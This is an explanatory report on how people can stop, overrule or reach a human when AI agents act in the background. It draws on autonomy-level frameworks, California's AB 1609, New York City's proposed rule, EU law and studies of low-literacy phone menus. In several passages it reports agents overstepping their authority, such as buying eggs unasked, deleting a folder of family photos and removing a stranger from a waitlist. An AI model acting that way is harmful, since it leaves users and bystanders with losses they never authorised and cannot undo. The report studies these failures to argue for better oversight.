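# Human override and escalation for AI agents acting without a live call

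## What override and escalation mean when nobody is on the line

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as filling in a website form, sending a message or moving money between accounts. Some agents act only while a person watches and types, while others work alone and the person learns later what they did. Override and escalation are the controls people use to stop an agent, overrule it or reach a human.

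Override is any act by which a person blocks, stops, changes or reverses what an automated system does. Escalation passes a decision or a case from the system to a human, either because the person asks for one or because the system meets a condition its builders set. A customer who cancels an automated payment overrides the system without involving anyone else. If she demands to speak to a clerk instead, she escalates the case, but the payment still goes through unless the system holds it while she waits.

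*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a demanding standard for override, under the heading of interruptibility. Operators can pause an agent, redirect it, stop it and undo what it did at any moment, and the agent cannot interfere with those powers. The EU's AI Act refers to a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk systems. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that a button settles little by itself, because somebody still has to decide who may press it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

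Who may override an agent depends on whom the agent works for. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. An affected person bears the result of the agent's action without having instructed it, as a customer does when a company's agent closes her account. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the two because affected people neither granted the agent its authority nor operate it, and so need their own channels for notice, for contesting a decision and for remedy. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected and classified 695 publicly reported failures. In one, an agent trying out a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist. Asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the place. The member who lost it had no dealings with the agent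 or its user, and no control in the agent's interface could have helped.

Joan is 76, reads little, and owns a basic phone that makes calls and receives text messages but runs no apps. She and everything that happens to her here are invented. Her agent, which runs on a provider's computers, pays her bills from her bank account and renews her prescriptions at the pharmacy. She is the user of that agent. Her electricity company also runs an agent, which flags unpaid accounts and schedules disconnections. She is an affected person in relation to the company's agent, with no login and no settings.

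### What a live call supplies without anyone designing it

A live call is an open phone or chat session in which the person is present and the system waits for them to take their turn. A background agent carries out its task without a live call with the person it affects. Moving from a live call to a background agent removes four protections that the call provided.

On a live call, the system knows somebody is there. If Joan hangs up halfway through paying a bill by phone menu, the session ends, normally with the bill unpaid. A background agent gets no such signal, and a person may not have started its work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email or a changed database record starts the agents, and no human is involved in running them.

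Joan can also interrupt a call, by talking over the machine, pressing a key or hanging up. To interrupt a background agent she first has to find out that it is doing something and then reach it by some other route, which may not exist. Two of the five browser agents in the index, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, give the user no means of involvement between the request and the result. Across all 30, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop in 20. (They worked from public documentation and did not test the agents, so some of the rest may have a control that nobody wrote down.)

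Programmers' habits show how much interruption depends on being present. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a second-hand account of research by the AI company Anthropic, describes its coding agent working unattended for stretches, the longest lasting more than forty minutes. Experienced users approve fewer single steps but interrupt more often when something looks odd. Supervising an agent this way is sensible for someone at the computer, but it doesn't help Joan while she is at the shops.

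A live call gives a person the chance to object, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Perez recounts an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his clothing. Riders went past him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed it. He died ten days later.

A decent phone menu also tells the caller what is about to happen, reading out the payee and the amount before it takes the keypress that sends the money. An agent working in the background may give no such warning. In a case collected by Wang and colleagues, a user asked an agent, Claude Cowork, to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some fifteen years of family photographs had gone. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes that the agent prepare everything, state exactly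 what it will do and what that will change, and ask for approval before it acts. The statement has to name the action and its key details, since a bare "are you sure?" gives the user nothing definite to authorise. For Joan it would also have to be spoken, because she cannot read a text message.

The last protection is that the system waits for an answer. On a call, it stops after speaking, and if Joan says nothing, a typical phone menu repeats the question or ends the call. In a background agent, a programmer has to write that wait. *Nexus* (2026), a framework for running agents across cloud services and personal devices, lets an agent suspend itself until it gets a reply. Harmless work, such as looking up past records, can continue, but an action that needs consent has to wait for it. An unreachable channel, an expired question or a cancelled question does not count as a yes.

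*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a pause that suspends the agent until a condition resolves or an optional time limit runs out. Execution resumes in either case. The paper's worked example is an automatic re-check, not a question to a person. If a builder used this pause to wait for Joan's approval and she missed the call, the agent would resume when the time limit ran out as though she had approved, unless a later check stopped it.

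Joan loses less with the electricity company's agent than this suggests, because she also had no chance to speak when billing software ran overnight.

### Before, during and after

Wang and colleagues sort the controls a person needs by when they apply: before an action, limiting what the agent will do; during it, stopping the agent; and afterwards, reversing the action.

*Before* the action, a person can set a limit or give an approval. A limit is a standing rule, such as no payment above a certain sum and none to a new payee. An approval answers an approval request, a message in which the agent asks to take one specific action. Limits suit Joan because she can set them once, with help, and they can protect her while she sleeps. Whether the agent keeps to them depends on how they are set. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into the same channel as the instructions becomes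 one more request for the model to weigh. Zhu and Cai want limits set outside natural language, as software-enforced permissions that specify the accounts, the operations, the maximum value and the expiry date. In one everyday case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang and colleagues observe that if the agent had only been able to report, he would have received a list.

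For an affected person, "before" mostly means notice. Joan cannot cap what the electricity company's agent does, but a warning two weeks before a disconnection gives her time to object. To object, she needs to know who is acting. For 21 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

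*During* the action, a person can stop it if it lasts long enough. Wang and colleagues coded 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of them the agent was working with high autonomy, though high-autonomy cases make up only 242 of the 695 incidents. They rightly decline to infer how common this is in ordinary use, since journalists report the spectacular failures. Still, it is clear how this happens, since software can finish a consequential step faster than a person can react. Even a timely stop can halt only the agent. *Nexus* cautions that cancelling a wait on the agent's side does not establish that the remote action has stopped. If Joan's agent has already sent the payment order, halting the agent does not stop the order now at the bank.

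Stopping an agent can also cause harm, which discussions of stop buttons tend to obscure. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button needlessly can injure the people riding it. If a wrong bill alarms Joan and she stops her agent completely, it also stops renewing her prescriptions, and she may not notice until her tablets run out.

After an agent has acted, a person can only seek to reverse the action or appeal it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates two things that builders often treat as one. Whether a human must approve an action is a choice about the design of the oversight, while whether anyone can undo it depends on what the tool does and how difficult a rollback is in practice. A builder can add an approval step to Joan's bill payments next week, but adding an "undo" button won't make a settled transfer reversible. Approval and reversibility are only partly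 interchangeable. A missed approval matters less when an action is easy to reverse, but when nobody can reverse it, a human has to intervene beforehand. Zhu and Cai describe asking only after an irreversible act as "notification rather than control".

Appeal is how an affected person seeks reversal, and it nearly always requires escalation. Joan cannot undo a disconnection herself, so she has to reach someone at the electricity company who can, and that person has to believe her.

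### Five levels of autonomy, by the role of the user

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways researchers grade an agent's autonomy: by how well the agent performs tasks, by its role in the interaction, and by the user's role. Only the last bears directly on override, and its best-known version is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a decision developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. To illustrate this, it describes one agent, with the same model, tools and research task, at each of the paper's five levels.

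| Level | Role of the user | What the user does | Controls the agent must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it | Planning in the user's hands; no action without a call or an approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution; can take over at any point | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and executes | Ways to draw out detailed feedback, beyond a simple yes or no |
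| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions for asking that the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

Background agents are mostly in the bottom two rows, where the user is an approver or an observer. The agent contacts an approver when it has failed, lacks a password or other credential, or needs approval for a consequential action. The approver can specify beforehand which actions require her approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how the agent should recognise a consequential action that nobody listed, and how to prevent approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without properly reviewing them. An observer can watch the agent but cannot give input or change its course, and the off switch shuts down all activity at once. Feng and colleagues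 suspect that the risks at this level outweigh the benefits in most cases.

A product can fall on more than one row. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it.

An agent that phones Joan before each payment puts her at level 4, as an approver. If it texts her the same request and takes silence for consent, she is still nominally an approver but in practice an observer. She is a poor observer, since she cannot read the logs either, and the off switch would stop her prescriptions as well as her bill payments. The level describes the role the design offers her, whether or not she can fill it.

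Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an agent's actions can be approved without any human involvement. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a rival scale based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume. At its middle level, agents carry out multi-step tasks but remain supervised, interruptible and reversible. A coding agent whose changes a colleague can roll back would qualify, but an agent that issues commands to a chemical plant would not. This comes closer to what Joan needs from her agent, because it makes reversibility a condition of permission.

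Feng and colleagues treat whoever issued the request as the user, so the user of the electricity company's agent is the company. The company can take any role from operator to observer, with the approvals or off switch that come with that role. Joan, whose electricity supply is at stake, has no role in their table.

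## Ways to reach a person on an automated line, and what the law requires

To appeal against a disconnection, Joan has to phone the electricity company, where an interactive voice response (IVR) system answers with recorded or synthetic speech and takes keypresses or spoken replies. An exit is the keypress, phrase or button that takes her from the automated service to a human. Some exits work only if she knows about them and others require nothing of her, but a company can make any exit useless without removing it.

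### Exits the caller has to find

Pressing a key is the oldest way to reach a person on an automated line. Each key sends a pair of tones that the IVR identifies, and one key, traditionally zero, starts a transfer to staff. This works on Joan's basic phone, on a bad line and in a noisy kitchen, whatever the caller's accent. Whether callers who read little cope better with keys or with speech is a separate question.

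Pressing a key to reach a person usually fails because the caller never hears about the option. The menu may mention it last, after seven other choices, or only on a second menu that most callers never reach. A company can also leave it out of the recording, so only people who have read about it elsewhere can use it. It may also disable the key, so that pressing zero plays an error message and repeats the menu.

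A caller can say "agent" or "I want to talk to someone", and the software matches the words to a command. This suits people who can't see the keypad or can't place their problem in the menu. Older systems recognise only a short list of phrases, so they miss requests worded differently, and a strong accent or a television in the background can also prevent them from recognising a request. Systems built on language models accept almost any wording, but they can respond by asking what the caller needs, try to solve whatever she describes, and ask again when that fails. A rule that New York City proposed in October 2026 would forbid this. According to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), a customer who asks for a person would not have to go through further automated steps or give a reason.

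A button in a chat window or an app avoids recognition errors, and anyone who can read the label knows what it does. Joan can't use one because she has no screen. Even people with screens may struggle to find the button when designers put it under a help menu or show it only after the chatbot has failed several times. Some buttons also stay on the screen after hours, when no staff are available to respond.

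### Exits that need no request

An IVR can also transfer a caller who hasn't asked for a person, after repeated errors or silence. In VoiceXML, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for phone menus, the software raises one event when the caller stays silent and another when it cannot match the reply to anything it expects. It counts these events, and the programmer decides what happens at each count. Typically the system repeats the question the first time, rewords it the second time and transfers the call the third time, but the programmer can just as easily have it end the call.

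This exit suits callers who don't know they can ask for a person, who have frozen, or who have put the phone down to look for a bill. But it responds only to failures the software can detect. It isn't triggered when a caller confidently picks the wrong option or gets a fluent answer to a question she didn't ask. The counters also reset each time the caller re-enters a menu. If the second failure sends her back to the main menu, she can loop indefinitely without reaching the third, even if no programmer intended it.

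Makers of chat systems use broader triggers. The payments news site PYMNTS reports in *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* that companies can set Salesforce's Agentforce to offer a human after a fixed period without a resolution. Such a timer catches callers who are getting fluent but useless answers, whom an error counter misses.

A transfer may still fail to connect the caller to a person. In a VoiceXML blind transfer, the system passes the call on and disconnects without learning whether anybody answered. In a bridged transfer, it stays connected and can take the caller back if the line is busy or nobody picks up. If the company's staff leave at six and a caller rings at ten past, a blind transfer may connect them to a recording of the opening hours before the line goes dead. The IVR will still log the transfer as successful. The system could prevent this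 by checking staff hours before transferring the call, or by using a bridged transfer with somewhere useful to send the caller afterwards.

The last way to reach a person is a scheduled callback. The caller leaves a number, the company names a time, and a human phones her. This helps people who pay by the minute or can't sit on hold at work. But Joan has to be reachable when the company chooses to ring, and she may be at the shops or may ignore unknown numbers because of fraud. If the company closes the case after one unanswered call, she has to start the menu again, perhaps with a day less before the disconnection.

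### What a company gains by hiding the exit

Companies that run automated lines commonly track a containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching staff. That share includes callers who gave up as well as callers whose problem the system solved.

Suppose 1,000 people phone about their bills. The system solves the problem for 500, another 100 hang up in frustration, and 400 reach staff. Containment, the share of calls that never reach staff, is (500 + 100) / 1,000, or 60%. The company then moves the option to reach a human to the end of its longest menu, and 200 more callers give up. The system still solves 500 problems, but containment rises to 80% and staff take half as many calls. This appears as an improvement on the manager's report, even though 200 more people got no help.

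Some callers who hang up will phone again, which costs the company money, and some will change supplier. This limits what the company gains from hang-ups, though not by much where there is only one electricity supplier. A repeat call that ends in another hang-up also adds to the count of contained calls.

Software makers may have a similar incentive. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, now separately counts conversations that AI starts and a human finishes, and according to the article's summary no longer charges for them. This is fair to Zendesk's clients, who would otherwise pay for work the software didn't finish. But it also means Zendesk earns more when fewer customers reach a person, unless it can tell customers who got what they wanted from those who left.

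Evidence that companies act on these incentives is limited. Samuel Levine, an enforcement official who heads New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, alleges that companies use technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The city also cited older research by the consultancy Gartner. *AI Customer Service Rules*, a summary on the small-business site Under30CEO, reports that chatbots in that research resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. If a company's chatbot resolved 17% of billing disputes and kept 60% of them from reaching a person, 43 of every 100 customers with a dispute would leave with it unsettled. Newer systems may do better than the ones Gartner studied.

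The California Senate Judiciary Committee's (2026) analysis of the state's bill on the subject cites a poll in which 70% of Americans called automated phone systems frustrating compared with live staff. None of these figures measures how often companies hide the option to reach a person or how many callers give up because of it. To find out, researchers would have to compare requests for a human with their outcomes, and companies hold those records.

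### California's fifteen minutes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Maine and Utah had already required chatbots to identify themselves, as National Law Review notes, but California also regulates how a customer gets from a chatbot to a person.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects customers whose account address is in California. During regular business hours, these businesses must offer a simple way to ask for a human on every customer service channel. Commonly understood commands, prompts, menu selections or spoken requests all qualify.

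Once a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect her to a human within 15 minutes; or
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day of the request, at which a human will call or connect with her.

After a caller reaches someone, the business must try not to keep her waiting more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total across holds, waits and escalation queues. Businesses subject to the state's rule on pharmacists' consultations can instead return a call within one business hour. None of these time limits applies to requests made by email, web form or voicemail.

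The choice between 15 minutes and an appointment makes the law much weaker than its headline suggests. The bill that Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) introduced in January required a live representative within five minutes. A later draft, summarised in a committee analysis from the California Legislature, allowed 15 minutes but let the customer choose between connecting as soon as feasible and making an appointment, and between text, email and telephone. It also required the business to estimate the customer's wait. The final text drops both choices and the estimate. On its face, a company could comply by offering every caller an appointment tomorrow, which would not help Joan if the electricity company means to cut her off this afternoon.

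The wording also leaves room for companies to hide the option of reaching a person. According to the Senate committee, the June version required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" feature for requesting a human. The enacted text keeps only "simple". An IVR that responds to the word "agent" but never tells callers to say it arguably complies, because the customer can make the request with a commonly understood command. A court might read "simple" more generously to callers, but legislators removed "conspicuous", which would have settled the matter.

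The law also doesn't require the person who answers to be able to help. In a June letter, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute limit or only one capable of resolving the issue. The final definition covers any natural person who provides direct customer service or support for the business, whether or not they have authority to resolve the problem. Joan could reach someone in four minutes and find that they have no power to put a disconnection on hold. The one-hour cap on escalation queues would then limit her wait for someone more senior, but only if the company employs such a person and the first representative agrees to transfer her.

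A business meets the good-faith standard by using commercially reasonable and practicable standards that it designed to achieve compliance. It needs a credible plan for meeting the limits, but missing them on a particular call does not by itself break the law. The statute also excuses failures due to emergencies, computer or telecommunications outages, and unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's control. These excuses include grid emergencies and deliberate power shutoffs for public safety, so Joan may find the line least dependable when the power is out.

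The exemptions are long. They cover:

- telephone and water services that already comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules
- hospitals, for nearly all communications connected with care or payment
- consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile credit files
- lines that serve only employees or other businesses

The definition of "services" also excludes services, or parts of services, that offer a free option with the chance to pay later. Electricity suppliers are not on the list of exemptions.

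Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609 directly. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each one after that. For a company at the revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue, so the deterrent depends on how many violations a prosecutor can count. Customers may still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. National Law Review points out that a plaintiff could use a breach of AB 1609 as the basis for such a claim.

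### New York City's single step

New York City's proposal, published on 20 October 2026, does not specify a number of minutes. According to the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, it covers phone menus as well as AI chatbots. The city's announcement mentioned no minimum business size.

Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) describes three requirements. A business must promptly disclose that the customer is dealing with an automated system. It may not claim that customer service is available while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their inquiries, or giving them irrelevant or wrong answers. It must also offer a single-step transfer to a human or, if no human is available, instructions for reaching one.

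The single step can be a button, a voice command or a menu selection. Requiring a single step is stricter than California's "simple" feature because it rules out questions between asking for a person and getting one. When nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can use a weaker alternative. It can give its opening hours, a phone number, a live chat, an email address or a form, or let the customer leave a message and tell her when to expect a reply. The business could therefore lawfully give Joan an email address, even though she doesn't use email.

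According to National Law Review, the proposed rule would presume that a business has committed a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice if it uses an automated system without one of the specified routes to a human. The city would have to show only that the route was missing, not that a particular customer was deceived. The business would then have to rebut the presumption before the court or tribunal. California's good-faith standard favours the business, because a reasonable plan excuses a missed deadline.

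Businesses would also have to keep machine-readable records for at least three years. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) lists logs of every covered interaction, the disclosures made at the start, annual data totals, and proof of the alternatives offered to people who wanted a human. These records could supply the evidence missing from the argument about hidden exits, because the city could compare how often customers at two similar companies asked for a person and how often they got one. The records would also contain people's complaints and billing troubles, so every covered business would have to keep them secure.

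Civil fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones within two years of an earlier penalty. The city could also order compensation. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, says airlines and national banks would be exempt because they answer to federal regulators, but National Law Review treats the question as unsettled for banks. A separate city bill, the POWER Act, would let customers and some nonprofit organisations sue. Its current version would let them claim statutory penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, possibly including violations of this rule.

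Published dates for the rule's public hearing differ. National Law Review and La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana* give 19 November, while Legal 500's article of 30 October gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline. The city may have moved the date. WilmerHale still described the rule as a proposal on 26 November, so businesses do not have to comply with it yet.

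### Human contact under European law

European Union law gives people no general right to reach a human at a company, but narrower rules apply in some cases. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, such as marketplaces and social networks, to give users a contact point with a choice of means of communication that do not rely solely on automated tools. A marketplace therefore can't offer a chatbot as the only way to contact it.

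Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance. When the seller uses online tools, such as a chatbot that explains a loan, the consumer has a right to request and obtain human intervention before she signs, and in justified cases afterwards. The timing makes sense because a person who misunderstands a loan needs to talk to somebody before it binds her.

Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 comes closest to AB 1609. It bars the companies it covers from relying on automated answering alone, and it sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Because the target covers only a share of calls, it can set a short limit and still allow for some longer waits. California instead set a longer limit for each request, with an excuse for companies that tried to meet it.

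### Cost, clocks and scripted staff

In April CalChamber (2026) told legislators that the March version of AB 1609 would place "massive costs" on large businesses. According to National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, warns that New York's rule may raise prices. Some of this must be right, since staff have to be paid. Supporters reply that bad automation wastes customers' time. The Senate committee's analysis also argues that a chatbot saves the company a salary while the customer spends longer on a problem that a person could have settled in five minutes. Neither side has published an estimate that counts both the expense to businesses and the time customers lose. The cost objection is weaker against California's law than against New York's proposal, because California's law exempts every business with revenue of $500 million or less, while New York's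 might require a shop with a cheap chatbot to keep three years of logs.

InternetWorks, an industry group, argued that AB 1609 would discourage useful AI, because a company offering a chatbot to a few users could take on costly duties to all its users, including those on free services. The final text addresses much of this by exempting services with a free option and by not requiring a company to create a phone line if customers can promptly reach a human some other way. InternetWorks also argued that secure online tools can be safer than a phone call for checking identity. That is probably true for many customers, but Joan would be unable to use them.

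The objection to fixed time limits has had more influence. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, called the original five-minute limit too rigid. InternetWorks made a related objection to the 15-minute version, arguing that deadlines push staff to rush one customer to get to the next. The law limits waiting time but not the length of a conversation, so a company can comply by hiring more staff instead of rushing customers. But rushing them is cheaper, and nothing in AB 1609 detects it. The number of staff needed to meet a 15-minute limit can be calculated using queueing theory.

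Fifteen minutes may also be too lenient. The Senate committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, of whom 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait eleven minutes or more. This means about 23% of everyone surveyed would wait more than five minutes, and about 13% would wait at least eleven. Survey answers are a poor guide to how long people will wait when their electricity is at stake. Even so, a company could comply by connecting every request in fourteen minutes and still lose most of its callers before they reach a person.

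Steven Fulop, who leads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. That is a fair question about the rule against unhelpful answers, and lawyers will argue over what "unreasonably" means. The question doesn't arise for the single-step transfer duty, because the customer decides for herself that the chatbot has failed and need not explain why.

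Levitin also doubts that human representatives will resolve much if they have to follow scripts or lack authority, and this objection is harder to answer. Supporters of the rule stress refunds, billing corrections and cancellations, where automated systems do most harm, but replacing software with a clerk doesn't help a customer who needs a refund if neither can issue one. A scripted clerk's one advantage is that she may notice a case doesn't fit the script and report it, which only helps if the company has given her someone to report it to. AB 1609 guarantees access to a person but doesn't require that person to have authority to decide the case, and the published accounts of New York's proposal mention no such requirement either. This seems a more serious fault than the length of the wait, and a statute could fix it by requiring that whoever answers can at least suspend the disputed action.

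### Duties that apply when nobody has called

All the duties to provide a way to reach a person begin when a customer makes contact, but the electricity company's agent might schedule a disconnection without ever speaking to Joan. A different group of laws applies to decisions like that.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If Joan lived in the EU, a fully automated disconnection would probably fall under Article 22.

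European data-protection authorities also address the problem of the powerless clerk in their guidance on Article 22, under which human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. AB 1609's definition of a human agent contains no similar requirement. The guidance exists because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automation and no longer applies once a person genuinely takes part, which gives companies a reason to add a token human.

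Colorado will require something comparable from 1 January 2027. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", and it provides for human review at the consumer's request. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at an October hearing on the detailed rules disagreed about what makes a review meaningful, including whether to judge it by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Independence and quality look like the better test, since a reviewer who upholds a correct decision has still done the job, but a company whose reviewers never change a decision should have to explain why.

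Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can halt them with a "stop" button and disregard or reverse their output. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The overseers work for the company that runs the system, so Article 14 doesn't give Joan a stop control. An agent that pays household bills is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

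A broader principle is already in force in New York City, where three agencies said in a policy statement of 1 October 2026 that an entity cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law on the grounds that it relied on AI. The statement specifically mentions representations by chatbots "and other agentic systems", Legal 500 reports. The principle applies whether or not anyone phoned, but it assigns responsibility only after the event and doesn't give anyone a way to intervene.

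| Rule | What brings the duty into play | Effect on a background agent |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | A customer asks for a human during an interaction | None until she makes contact |
| New York City's proposed rule | A customer makes an inquiry | None until she makes contact |
| Digital Services Act, Article 12 | A user wants to contact an online intermediary | None on the agent's actions; secures a way to complain |
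| Directive 2023/2673 | A consumer deals with a financial seller's online tools | Little, unless she asks for a human |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision significantly affects a person | Reaches it; she can contest the decision |
| Colorado's ADMT Act | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | Reaches it; human review on request |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A provider supplies a high-risk system | Reaches it, if high-risk; the company's overseers hold the controls |
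| New York City's policy statement | A business breaks an existing law using AI | Reaches it; responsibility after the event |

New York defines customer service as assistance "in response to an inquiry" from the consumer, according to National Law Review. AB 1609 likewise covers requests that customers make "during the customer interaction". Neither requires the electricity company to phone Joan before its agent acts, or to delay the disconnection while she waits in the queue. The rights under the GDPR and in Colorado don't depend on an open call, but Joan would still have to learn of the decision and ask for the review, and she may do neither if the notice comes in writing.

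These rules mostly don't cover the agent that works for Joan. If its provider has more than $500 million in revenue and charges her a subscription, AB 1609 gives her a way to reach a person on the provider's support line, but no way to interrupt a payment. If the provider also offers a free version, it may not have to give her access to a person either, depending on how courts read the exclusion for services with a free option.

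Joan might also have her agent phone the electricity company and ask for a human. AB 1609 defines a customer as a natural person and does not address requests that software makes for a customer, so the company could argue that its 15 minutes never started.

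## Evidence from phone services for people with low literacy

A legal right to reach a human helps Joan only if she can get through the menu or understand the message that offers it. For about twenty years, researchers have tested how people who read little or nothing cope with automated phone services, mostly in India, Pakistan and parts of Africa. Most studies measured whether people could finish a task or give correct information, and hardly any looked at refusing, stopping or asking for a person. But the results are still relevant to override, because someone who can't get through a menu to send money probably can't get through a similar one to stop a payment.

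### Text, speech, pictures and a live operator

*Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) began with fieldwork covering 90 people in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa. All could read little or nothing but could handle some numbers. None had used a computer, and 40 did not use a mobile phone.

At first, 56 of the 90 people could not understand or navigate a menu with several levels, even to return a missed call. The other 34 managed on their own handsets, but 23 of them failed on a different model, which suggests that they had memorised a sequence of keypresses. Everyone was comfortable with the digit keys and the keys that start and end a call. Half had trouble with keys whose function changes between screens. People who had to type a code of digits and symbols could not find the star and hash signs.

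This evidence favours using a digit rather than star or hash to exit an automated line, and using the same digit in every menu. It also means that hanging up was the one override everybody already knew, which has no equivalent for a background agent.

The team then tested 58 adults from slum communities in Bangalore on a mobile banking service. Each had to send 400 rupees to a sibling in urgent need, using one of three versions. The first had written menus in Kannada, the local language. In the second, people listened to a voice and answered by speaking. The third showed drawings with recorded instructions, and people answered by pressing keys. Nobody had any training, but an experimenter prompted people who got stuck.

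None of the 20 people who used written menus finished. With speech, 13 of 18 finished, taking an average of 5.2 minutes and four prompts. All 20 people who used drawings finished, but they took 13 minutes and needed 14 prompts. Their success therefore depended on a helper in the room as well as the drawings, and Joan's phone couldn't show the drawings.

The failures with speech are more instructive because a hidden experimenter, rather than software, listened and played the recorded replies, so speech recognition errors did not cause them. Some people took the recording for a real person and kept answering "What Sir?", while others did not know the banking terms in their own language. All seven people who had used a voice menu before succeeded, compared with six of the 11 who had not. Medhi and colleagues also counted the task as failed if someone took one wrong turn, such as opening the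 account summary, and could not get back to the payment.

People using the drawings hesitated for a different reason. They feared that pressing a key might break the phone. Anyone with that fear will also hesitate to press a stop key.

In a second test, 13 health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat reported tuberculosis patients' symptoms by electronic form, by coded text message and by phoning a live operator, who repeated each answer. All could read and had practised until they got it right. The error rate was 4.2% with forms, 4.5% with text messages and 0.45% (a single mistake) with the operator. Because one of the researchers played the operator, an ordinary call centre might make more errors. The charity involved still dropped its plan for electronic forms and chose an operator.

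Of the 26 errors in that test, 12 could have endangered a patient, and a trained reviewer could have spotted only one of those 12 from the data. Software that checks for impossible values will miss a severe cough recorded as mild, because the entry is plausible, so somebody has to ask the person who knows the correct answer.

### The same interview by machine and by a person

In *Man versus Machine*, Chakraborty, Medhi and colleagues contacted 31 low-income drivers in India, many of them looking for work, to give them the same 25-question job interview twice, once by IVR and once by live operator, in random order. The questions asked about things like age, expected salary and willingness to work nights. Twenty drivers completed both interviews. Three in five had ten years of schooling or less, but 17 of the 20 had used an IVR before, so they knew more about phone menus than most of the people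 in Bangalore.

When a driver's two answers differed, the researchers asked him which was right. The IVR had recorded 20 wrong answers out of 500, or 4.0% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.1%). This design measures the IVR's errors against the operator's record, so it cannot show how accurate the operator was.

For some questions the IVR read the answer back and asked the driver to press 1 to keep it or 2 to change it. The researchers used the recordings to count the errors there would have been if every driver had kept his first answer. They found 32 instead of 20, so reading back had prevented 12. All 12 were in numeric answers that could have several digits. For instance, a man who had keyed in the sample age from the instructions could hear it read back as his own and notice the mistake. Nobody changed a correct number to a wrong one. But reading back made no difference to multiple-choice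 answers, and seven wrong numbers went uncorrected.

Asking for confirmation can also teach a bad habit. In an early trial, one driver assumed that every question ended with a request to confirm, so he pressed 1 after every answer. The IVR took some of these presses as replies to questions he had not yet heard. His habit was close to approval fatigue, and it formed within one phone call. The researchers fixed the problem by making the IVR say "next question" and ignore the keypad until it had finished speaking.

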